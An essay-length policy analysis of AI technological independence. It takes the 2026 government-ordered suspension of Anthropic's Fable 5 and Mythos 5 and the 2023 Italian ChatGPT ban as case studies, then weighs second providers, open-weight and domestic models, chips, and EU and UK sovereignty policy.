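On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest AI models for all customers worldwide because the US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. The models came back 19 days later, well within the three months that a change of supplier can take under the EU's Data Act. The suspension directly tests the premise that technological independence removes another party's power to cut a user off. It showed that governments can and will use this power, but most users seem to have lost little.

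### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

A week before the release, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give them up to 30 days' access to new models before launch. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to the trade publication Compliance Week. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

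At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even someone who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

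Allies got no special treatment at first. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access with everyone else. The British government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The French president warned European governments against building on models that someone might switch off overnight (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

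### The dispute over the reasons

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and said it feared that hostile actors could do the same. Officials particularly suspected that Chinese organisations might use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the weakness was narrow, and that other public models could do the same things without any bypass. Anthropic argued that almost no new model could be released if the government applied this standard to every company. It later tested several weaker models, including some from other developers, and concluded that the reported weakness hadn't exposed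 any abilities unique to its new model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the weakness minor. The government published no criteria for its decision, so its case is hard to assess. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The order applied export law in a new way. As an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains, it is unsettled whether an American company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, blames the lack of a federal AI law, which leaves the government to improvise with powers designed for other purposes.

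The service returned with a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and more staff and computing power for joint research.

### What users lost

Some businesses had built the suspended models into automated work, which stopped mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski say that customers usually had no contractual remedy, because the law had forced the supplier to withdraw the service. Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company could have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it, because some software moves to the newest model automatically.

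The think tank CEPA argues that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems. That is plausible, because Anthropic had given them Mythos 5 for its unusual ability to find security flaws. But there is no public evidence that an attack succeeded because they had lost access to it.

The best measurement comes from Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, which followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 before the order. Anthropic's coding tool can record which model helped with a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). These developers named Fable 5 in 82.3 percent of their pull requests while it was available, and named Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, in 74.6 percent during the suspension.

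The switch moved developers to a model that had scored lower on a well-known coding test. Opus 4.8 had solved 69.2 percent of the problems, compared with 80.0 percent for Fable 5. To estimate whether the switch slowed the developers down, Hua compared them with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that entered a project within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers opened about five pull requests a day, or 95 over the 19 days. Fable 5 would have got about one more of those into a project within a week by the central estimate, and about four more by the highest.

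Only 26.9 percent of the same developers' pull requests named Fable 5 in the two weeks after it returned. The stricter filter and the extra charge that many subscribers faced from 8 July may have put some developers off. Still, those who had badly missed the model would probably have gone back to it.

The suspension was a mild test of dependence because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few people could have built much around it, and a good substitute from the same company was ready at once. In terms of the earlier formula, both the daily loss and the time to replace the system were small. A firm that lost a model it had spent two years testing and tuning could suffer much more. Hua's measure also had little room to improve, since more than 90 percent of the developers' pull requests had succeeded even before Fable 5 came out. It captures whether developers finished their work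 but not how good the work was, because in a sample Hua checked, developers merged 95 percent of their own pull requests.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In an earlier case, people in Italy lost access to a whole service. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. The ban created a natural experiment, because researchers could compare Italians with people in countries where ChatGPT stayed available.

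*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports that software releases by Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation halved in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. The chance that such a developer would publish a release on a given day fell from about 2.4 to 1.2 percent, then recovered. The result is often quoted as a halving of Italian developers' output, but broader measures of their output didn't change significantly.

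The same researchers, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They compared the output of more than 36,000 developers over four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant overall effect on output. Experienced developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems, while less experienced ones became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban. Perhaps ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, or had distracted them.

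Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Code* by studying four months instead of eight working days. Among 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal, losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 percent, or a little more than one day's work every four weeks, and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Inexperienced developers lost the most productivity, the opposite of Kreitmeir and Raschky's result. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge the effect, because software projects go through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. That seems right for the overall loss of productivity, but it doesn't fully explain why beginners did better at first.

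Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9 percent during the ban. A month of slightly slower work would hardly explain a gap of that size, but nobody knew at the time how long the ban would last, and investors may have expected worse. There is also some direct evidence of disruption in finance. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms.

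During the ban, Italians could still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and interest in tools that hide a user's location jumped. Bonabi and colleagues checked for such workarounds and concluded that they made little difference to the results. But ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so the Italian case, like the 2026 suspension, can't show what happens when people lose a system they have relied on for years.

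### Two other disputes over access

A supplier can also restrict a government. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Bove. The department turned away from its supplier, which is easier for a rich organisation that can go to other American AI companies. The government's break with Anthropic was not complete, since federal agencies were among the organisations it allowed to use Mythos 5 again in June.

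Access also matters to people who check whether models are safe. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK AI Security Institute usually tests such models before their public release, but the White House reportedly asked both companies not to share these with the institute until American authorities had finished their own tests (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior American official defended the request as normal policy for new models from American companies.

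The institute offers a second opinion on the safety of these models, which is most useful before release, when a developer can still fix what the testers find. Britain had experts who could test the models, but they needed permission to do so. The exclusion wasn't total or permanent, at least for OpenAI, because on 1 December the institute published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, with its safeguards switched off.

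### One government behind every supplier

Because the June order covered only two models from one company, an account with OpenAI or Google would have been an adequate backup for most purposes. If the order had covered every American AI company, a British firm with accounts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have lost access to all three at once.

Engineers call this a common cause of failure. Suppose that each year, each supplier has a 2 percent chance of failing a customer for its own reasons, such as bankruptcy, and each government has a 1 percent chance of ordering all its suppliers to cut that customer off. If these events are independent, the customer's chance of losing every supplier in a given year is as follows.

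| Suppliers | Chance of losing them all |
|---|---|
| One | 2.98% |
| Two in the same country | 1.04% |
| Ten in the same country | 1.00% |
| Two in different countries | 0.09% |

A second supplier in the same country removes almost all of the risk from company failures but none of the risk from the government. Adding eight more in that country barely helps. One supplier abroad helps far more, provided the two governments don't act together and the foreign supplier doesn't depend on American cloud services.

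An order against every American company is much less likely than the one in June, because those companies would lose a great deal of foreign business and every ally would be angered at once. But the government could reach a similar result gradually. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. Drawing on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, they compare AI to other networks in which a country at the centre can cut off the rest.

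Other countries have few suppliers to choose from. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. The Stimson Center, another think tank, thinks fear of losing American models could push countries towards Chinese ones. They would then depend on a government with its own export controls. China couldn't switch off an open-weight model that a customer had already downloaded, but it could stop its companies from releasing the next one.

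Satellite navigation followed a similar course. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that promises of access are never fully credible when one country controls something everyone needs. British and European plans for greater independence in AI are based on the same reasoning.

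Future orders might also last longer if AI companies learn to verify nationality. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 too, so they had a reason to press for its return. With nationality checks, the government could cut off only foreigners, few of whom can vote in American elections.

### Recall as a safeguard

The power to withdraw a model can also protect people. If a model turns out to help attackers break into hospitals or power grids, a company that runs it on its own machines can cut off all access within hours. Nobody can do that with a model that people have already downloaded. Loveless sets out the case for the government's order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this reading, export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and an AI model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of technology they are meant to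 control. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent legal process.

A recall is worthwhile if it prevents more expected damage than it causes. Suppose officials estimate a 1 percent chance that attackers will exploit a weakness before the company fixes it, and expect €5 billion of damage if they do. A recall that removes this risk prevents €50 million of expected damage. If the interruption costs users €20 million, the recall is a good decision, even if the weakness later turns out to be harmless. But if attackers could do 90 percent of the damage with other models that stay available, the recall prevents only €5 million of expected damage and isn't worthwhile.

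Anthropic's tests suggest that the June suspension was closer to the second case, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that it didn't improve safety at all. But the officials who issued the order couldn't be sure of this on 12 June, and might reasonably have worried that attackers would find a more serious way around the safeguards. Hua's results also help justify the order, since a recall that hardly slows programmers down is a precaution with little downside.

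Technological independence has a drawback in this case. A country with its own copy of Fable 5 could have kept using it during the suspension. That would have been an advantage if the order was a mistake, but if the model was dangerous, the copy would have stayed in use after everyone else had lost access.

Testing models before release would avoid some of this conflict, because nobody has built anything on an unreleased model. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Such tests would miss some weaknesses, so governments would probably still want the power to recall a model. They could make recalls less disruptive by publishing the criteria in advance and, when it is safe to do so, giving users a few days to switch.

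## Forms and degrees of technological independence

Technological independence comes in degrees. An office can gain some independence by opening an account with a second AI provider, while a country can spend billions on data centres and still rely on foreign chips. Governments usually use the term "AI sovereignty", which Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls "politically potent but analytically ambiguous". A government that hasn't decided which risks it wants protection from may pay for the wrong safeguards.

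### What independence is not

Technological independence doesn't require self-sufficiency. A hospital with a diesel generator is independent of the electricity grid for as long as its fuel lasts, although it neither refines diesel nor builds generators. Self-sufficiency doesn't guarantee a steady supply either. Brause and Mulani, in *Visions of Sovereign AI*, rate countries separately on autonomy (control over AI capabilities) and resilience (the ability to sustain them through shocks). A country that made all its chips in one factory would have plenty of autonomy, but a fire there could cut off its supply.

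Storing data within a country doesn't give that country control over the software that processes it. A ministry may keep its files in Paris but rely on software controlled by a company in Seattle, and if the company closes the account, the ministry loses the service. Local storage also doesn't fully determine who can read the files, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even if it is stored abroad.

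Legal sovereignty is a state's right to make and enforce rules on its own territory. Italy used it to block ChatGPT in 2023. But a state can stop a foreign company from serving its citizens far more easily than it can force the company to keep serving them.

Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* defines the term as infrastructure entirely operated, located and governed within one jurisdiction. A data centre in Manchester full of American chips might qualify, even though the United States could stop the sale of replacements. A British MP addressed the practical worry more directly in a March 2026 debate, proposing that sovereign technology is something "a foreign power could not switch off" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range of strategies that help a country make its own decisions. This definition is vaguer, but it makes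 it possible to ask what each strategy achieves.

Five measures come up repeatedly: a second provider, software that can switch models, an open-weight model run on one's own machines, a domestically trained model, and domestic computing power and chips. They differ in how they address the five harms of dependence, which are outages, withdrawal of access, changed prices or terms, shared errors, and steering of what users believe.

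### A second provider and software that can switch

The cheapest measure is usually a contract with a second AI company. The customer checks that the second model can do the work and keeps the account open. Most companies charge by the amount of text, so an idle account costs little, although guaranteed capacity in an emergency costs more. Testing is the main expense. An insurer with 300 prompts, for example, has to adapt them to both models and retest them whenever either model changes.

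A second provider protects the customer if one company has an outage, closes the account or raises its price, provided that the two don't run on the same cloud. It doesn't help if one government bars both companies from serving the customer, and it does little about shared errors, because rival models often fail on the same cases. It can expose a provider's crude attempts to steer its model's answers, but only if somebody compares the answers from both.

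The contract gives the customer an alternative, and a program called a gateway lets the customer switch to it quickly. The gateway sits between the application and the models. It takes each request in a standard form, translates it into the form a particular model expects, and tries another model if that one doesn't answer. If an application loses €1,000 for every hour it is down, cutting the time to switch from two days to a minute saves about €48,000 per failure.

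Some gateways are free, but they encourage developers to use only the features that all the models share, so the customer may give up whatever its main model does best. A broken gateway also cuts off every model at once. Since a gateway can switch models without anyone noticing, a hospital could spend a week relying on a model it had tested only on easy cases.

### An open-weight model on one's own machines

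An open-weight model is a set of files. Once an organisation has its own copy, the developer can't withdraw it, raise its price or change its behaviour from a distance. (The same is true of a copy in the hands of someone who wants to misuse it.)

Running the model still takes chips, and the largest models need many. The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, that is 2,800 gigabytes, which must fit in the combined memory of the chips that serve the model. With 192 gigabytes per chip, the model needs at least 15 chips, or in practice two servers of eight. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the memory needed, sometimes with a small loss of quality.

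Suppose each of the 16 chips costs €3 an hour, including its purchase price, power and cooling. The chips would then cost about €420,000 a year, and three engineers at €100,000 each would raise the total to €720,000. An office that could pay a provider €100,000 a year for the same work would be paying about seven times as much to be independent.

Many tasks don't need such a large model. A hospital might sort referral letters with a model that fits on a single chip, for perhaps €30,000 a year including part of an engineer's time. Whether even this is worthwhile depends on what the hospital already has. Suppose a breakdown would cost the hospital €1.8 million, each supplier has a 2 percent chance per year of failing it, and the American government has a 1 percent chance of cutting it off.

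| Arrangement | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| One American supplier | €54,000 |
| Two American suppliers | €19,000 |

If the hospital has only one supplier, a local model that always works could save up to €54,000 a year, so it is worth having. If the hospital already has two, the local model can save at most €19,000, less than it costs.

After installation, the engineers still have to secure the machines, patch the software that runs the model, watch for misuse and test replacements. Lambert (2025), a data scientist at the UK's Department for Business and Trade, writes about this approach in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*. The term "self-hosted" can also cover machines that an organisation rents. If it rents them from Amazon, the organisation controls the model, but Amazon can still close the account. This position is common among British public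 bodies, since 95 percent of them spent money on the large cloud companies in 2023/24, according to The Next Web (2026).

A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Its owner can give it the text of a new law, but that won't make it better at reasoning or programming, so the owner depends on somebody to keep releasing better models. The chips also need replacing. If they last five years and their owner normally replaces a fifth of them each year, an export ban would leave 80 percent of the computing power after one year and 40 percent after three. That is much less sudden than having an account closed, and it leaves some time to find another supplier.

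Offices that download the same model share its errors and blind spots, even though each owns its copy. The developer can't bias those copies later, but any bias from training remains. Chinese developers, for instance, work under content rules that affect how their models answer politically sensitive questions.

### How far behind open models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. On its index, which combines many tests, the average gap in scores was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and finds that the gap shrank from nearly ten months at the end of 2024 to two to three and a half months.

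These figures may make open models look better than they are. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Models can learn public questions in training, whether or not the developer intends it.

A lag of a few months behind closed models hardly matters for work that open models already do well, such as summarising a clinic's letters. But Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". The lag may matter to a team defending a power grid, for example, if attackers have the newer model.

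Closed developers also have newer models that they haven't released, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of them. An ordinary customer comparing open and closed models can ignore these, because they aren't for sale. But a defence ministry that wants to know how far its AI is behind the best in the world should assume the gap is longer than the published estimates.

Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a country that uses them to escape American control has to consider China's influence as well. If China stopped new releases, the country's existing copies would keep working but would gradually fall further behind.

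### A model trained at home

A country that trains its own model doesn't have to wait for foreign companies to release the next one. Switzerland has gone further toward this than most countries of its size. In September 2025, two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model available with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 percent of the data was not in English.

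Apertus is more open than most open-weight models because its makers also published the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the training, change the data or look for the source of an error. Its makers excluded text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, including text collected before the request.

The larger Apertus model would take roughly 90 days to train on 4,096 chips, by its makers' estimate. That is nearly 9 million chip-hours, or about €18 million at €2 an hour, excluding staff, data preparation and failed experiments. A small rich country can easily afford this. The model scored about as well on general language tests as a Meta model of the same size from July 2024, so it was more than a year behind when it came out. Catching up with the leaders would cost far more, and the country would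 have to pay again for every new generation of models.

A weaker model may be the better choice for some purposes. A Swiss court that must explain where its software's training data came from can do so with Apertus, but not with Kimi or GPT-6. Because its training data is different, Apertus might also make different errors from the leading models, although nobody has shown that it would give a good second opinion on their answers.

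When a country trains its own AI model, the power to influence users passes from foreign developers to domestic ones. If the government funds that model and requires every school to use it, citizens may have more reason to worry about bias than if they could choose among several foreign models. Publishing the training data and code makes deliberate bias easier to detect.

Apertus also shows where a domestic model stops being domestic. The supercomputer that trained it, Alps in Lugano, runs on Nvidia chips.

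### Domestic computing power and chips

A data centre at home protects a country if a foreign one fails or a foreign government orders it to stop serving outsiders. However, most of the money goes on equipment from abroad. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told a House of Commons committee in the summer of 2026 that chips account for 70 to 75 percent of a data centre's value.

The United Arab Emirates is an extreme case because its $20 billion data-centre project with OpenAI relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure (Benaich, 2025). Benaich, an investor in AI companies, argues that countries deepen their dependence by pushing for independence. Export controls can also delay the hardware, and US controls on Nvidia chips caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

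Some countries therefore want to design or make chips themselves. France's SiPearl designs processors, and Japan's Rapidus is building up advanced manufacturing. A country that only designs chips still needs someone to make them, usually TSMC. A factory needs ASML's lithography machines and materials from many countries. Even the United States can't make the most advanced AI chips without foreign equipment. China has perhaps gone furthest towards a complete domestic supply chain, largely because American export controls forced it to, but its chips are still less advanced than the leading ones.

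A country that can't make everything itself can instead make one thing that others can't do without. The Netherlands can't build an AI supply chain alone, but anyone who cuts it off has to consider ASML's response. This kind of leverage makes a cutoff more harmful to whoever imposes it, but they can still impose it, so the leverage works only if they take that harm into account.

### What each measure removes

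The table entries for a domestic model and for domestic computing power and chips show what each adds to running an open-weight model on one's own machines.

| Measure | Outage | Withdrawal | Price or terms | Shared errors | Steering | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider under contract | Reduced if the clouds differ | Reduced, unless one order covers both | Reduced | Mostly left | Easier to spot | Testing two models |
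| Software that can switch models | Shortened to minutes or less | Faster escape, same limits | Reduced further | Mostly left | Easier to spot | More testing, fewer special features |
| Open-weight model on one's own machines | One's own breakdowns instead of the supplier's | Removed for that copy | Removed for that copy | Left | No later changes, but built-in bias stays | Chips and skilled staff |
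| Domestically trained model | No change | Removed for future models, while chips last | Removed for future models | Reduced only if training differs enough | Passes to the domestic developer | Tens of millions of euros for a model well behind the leaders |
| Domestic computing power and chips | Fewer foreign failures | Removed as far as the domestic supply chain reaches | Often a higher price | Left | Left | Billions of euros and many years |

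The two most expensive measures do the least to reduce shared errors. A country could own its entire AI supply chain, from chip production to applications, and its doctors could still all miss the same tumour because they rely on one model.

### "Sovereign" AI for sale

Many governments try to gain technological independence by buying products, often from the companies they want to be independent of. The Stanford study *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) examined the main "sovereign" offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI. It concluded in July 2026 that these offers give countries more control over data and computing, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" their dependence on the five companies.

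The cloud offers come in three forms:

- The American company runs the cloud and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. This can stop Microsoft from reading stored data, but it can't make Microsoft keep the service running. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court, which implies that such an order is possible.
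- A local company runs the cloud with American technology. In France, S3NS uses Google's technology and belongs mostly to the defence company Thales. This arrangement is a better shield against American demands for data, though the operator presumably still needs Google's updates.
- The cloud runs on the customer's premises with no connection to the supplier's network. It could keep working after a cut-off for as long as the hardware and software lasted. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the main customers, and Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how disconnected some of these systems really are.

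AWS also has a separate European cloud, which The Republic of Agora (2025) reports will cost €7.8 billion. Only EU residents operate it, but AWS still owns it.

Nvidia sells complete data centres, which it calls AI factories, and had led or supported such projects in 25 countries by June 2026. It reportedly earns about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue, from sovereign AI. A customer that later buys chips from a rival such as AMD may have to rewrite much of its code. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* adds that Nvidia also offers its own cloud services and models, and trains local engineers to use its products.

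OpenAI offers countries access to its models rather than ownership of them. In June 2026 it had 18 national partnerships, under which it adapts its models to local languages and needs, but the partner countries can't inspect or modify the underlying systems. OpenAI itself decided to shelve its British data-centre project.

Meinhardt and colleagues worked from public announcements and a selection of offers, and didn't measure how long any country would need to replace its supplier, so their evidence that dependence remains is stronger than their evidence that it deepens. They also found that many projects gave local developers computing power they had never had. A country whose first AI data centre is full of Nvidia chips depends on Nvidia, but it can now run any open-weight model.

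Price is another argument for these products. Quartz reports that the big cloud companies can supply computing power faster and more cheaply than a government that builds its own, partly because they can bargain with Nvidia. A ministry that mainly fears leaks could reasonably buy an American cloud service and hold the encryption keys itself, but one that fears being cut off needs a system it can run without the provider.

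### The EU's sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against the two Claude models, the European Commission proposed measures to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The announcement, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), lists two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud and AI, and strategies for open-source software and for digital technology in energy.

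Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists an additional €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories (very large computing centres), and €2 billion over seven years for open source. Most of these are targets for combined public and private investment, so they don't show how much governments will spend. Open source gets less than 1 percent of the total, although shared software that anyone can copy and maintain is one of the cheaper ways to avoid depending on a single supplier. The chips law would also limit permitting to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026).

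The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would have the more direct effect on who can supply governments. It defines four levels of assurance for cloud services, which Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider demonstrates independence from countries outside the EU.
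3. The service meets EU requirements on ownership, control and staff.
4. The provider has full transparency and control over its supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU.

Each country would assess its public services and decide which level each one needs. A town's library catalogue might need only the lowest level, while a military command system might need the highest. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the Commission could let providers from approved foreign countries qualify for the third level under certain conditions.

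These levels usefully separate storing data in Europe from controlling the service that processes it, two things that much of the marketing confuses. The highest level looks difficult to meet. If "full control" includes the chips, it isn't clear how any European provider could have it while Nvidia designs them and TSMC makes them. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* calls the levels the most contested part of the proposal.

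Public bodies buying cloud and AI services would also have to consider "Union added value" alongside price, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). This could give European companies the steady customers they need to grow, but it could also leave taxpayers paying more for a worse service, especially if a provider faces little competition at the higher levels.

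The Act is a proposal that the Parliament and EU governments may change. In its present form, it would do little about shared errors or steering, because a ministry could meet every requirement for its cloud and still run a single Chinese open-weight model on it.

### Britain's choice of what to build

British policy assumes that the country can't make everything. Narayan described a "ladder" to the Commons committee, in which Britain would secure enough foreign chips now, buy from more suppliers, and build its own technology in selected areas such as the design of chips for running models. He rejected a fully domestic supply chain because using anything less than the best available AI could itself weaken security, for example in defence.

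Narayan said he had approached British chip companies and three American ones, Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, to diversify Britain's suppliers. Buying from the American three may get Britain better prices than buying only from Nvidia, but one US export order could still stop sales from all four. British-designed chips would help more, if Britain can find a company to manufacture them.

The June suspension made the government's critics more confident. On 7 July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) called for a clearer policy on technological sovereignty and warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" (quoted in eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*). According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, the committee also wants a clear framework for science partnerships,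 backed by delivery plans, and realistic ambitions in sectors such as AI, quantum technology and space. In *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, Saran (2026) goes further than Narayan, wanting Britain to build more of a full set of technologies, with better funding for startups.

The UK government has announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which covers chips, computing power, procurement, skills and investment. Its own offices are among those at risk of becoming dependent on a few AI companies. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

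In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what it would cost Britain to lose access to frontier models. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), which summarises the report, says the business and science department was to finish the assessment within weeks.

The answer will depend mostly on what the assessors assume. Britain produces about £3 trillion of goods and services a year, or £8.2 billion a day. If it lost access to only the newest models for 19 days, and output fell by 0.1 percent, the cost would be about £160 million. If it lost access to every American model for 90 days, and output fell by 1 percent, the cost would be about £7.4 billion. Only the second figure might justify a large programme of domestic AI, so a single figure would be of little use without its assumptions.

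Negotiating access to AI may cost a government less than building its own. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts, and invest only in the AI capability that a mid-sized country can afford. A government could still break such a guarantee in a crisis, but it would be breaking a promise to an ally. A guarantee might have spared British users the wait in June. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* also argues that access to advanced AI should be treated as a matter of national resilience.

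### National and shared projects

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued since 2023 that every country needs its own sovereign AI. Huang has a commercial interest in this because Nvidia sells AI chips, but there are good arguments for a national project. One government can decide quickly, choose its own languages and laws, and continue the project if it falls out with its neighbours. Benaich objects that most countries will spend heavily on models that lag behind the leading ones and still depend on foreign technology.

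Several countries could share the cost of staying reasonably close to the leading models. If that takes €2 billion a year, ten countries could each pay €200 million for work that none of them would fund alone. Existing shared projects are much smaller. About 20 European universities, companies and computing centres are developing open language models through OpenEuroLLM, which has a budget of €37.4 million.

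Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes another kind of sharing, a proposed "EuroCloud Federation" through which EU institutions and national public bodies could share cloud services. A country whose data centre failed might then borrow capacity from another, which would help regardless of who made the chips.

Sharing a project replaces dependence on a foreign supplier with dependence on partners. If each of ten members can block the project, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent. Members also tend to want contracts for their own companies in proportion to what they pay, which can put work in the wrong places and slow it down.

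Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, shows the benefits and drawbacks of building technology jointly. It gave the EU an alternative to America's GPS that no member would have built alone, but it arrived years later than planned. In July 2019 a fault stopped its main services for nearly a week, and most people didn't notice because their receivers also used GPS. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost access to its secure government signal when it left the EU. Britain considered building its own system, for an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but gave up in 2020.

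AI has an advantage over satellites here because models are much easier to copy. If each member of a shared project received the weights, code and training data as soon as they existed, a country that left or fell out with the others could keep everything made up to that point. Apertus already works this way for anyone who downloads it, although Switzerland alone paid for it. The chips can't be copied in the same way, so each member would still need enough computing power on its own territory to run the model without the others.

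## The safety case for fewer AI developers

If every member of a shared AI project has its own copy of the model, no partner can cut another off, but thieves have more places to steal the model from. Similarly, the more countries and companies build powerful AI, the more of them could cause a disaster through carelessness, bad luck or malice. This is the most serious objection to the fifth premise, that the benefits of diversity and independence outweigh the drawbacks.

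### When one failure is enough

Suppose there are *n* developers, each with an independent chance *p* of failing badly in some period. If harm requires all of them to fail, its probability is

*p*ⁿ

If one failure is enough, the probability is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 10, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 10 trillion, while the chance that at least one fails is about 40 percent.

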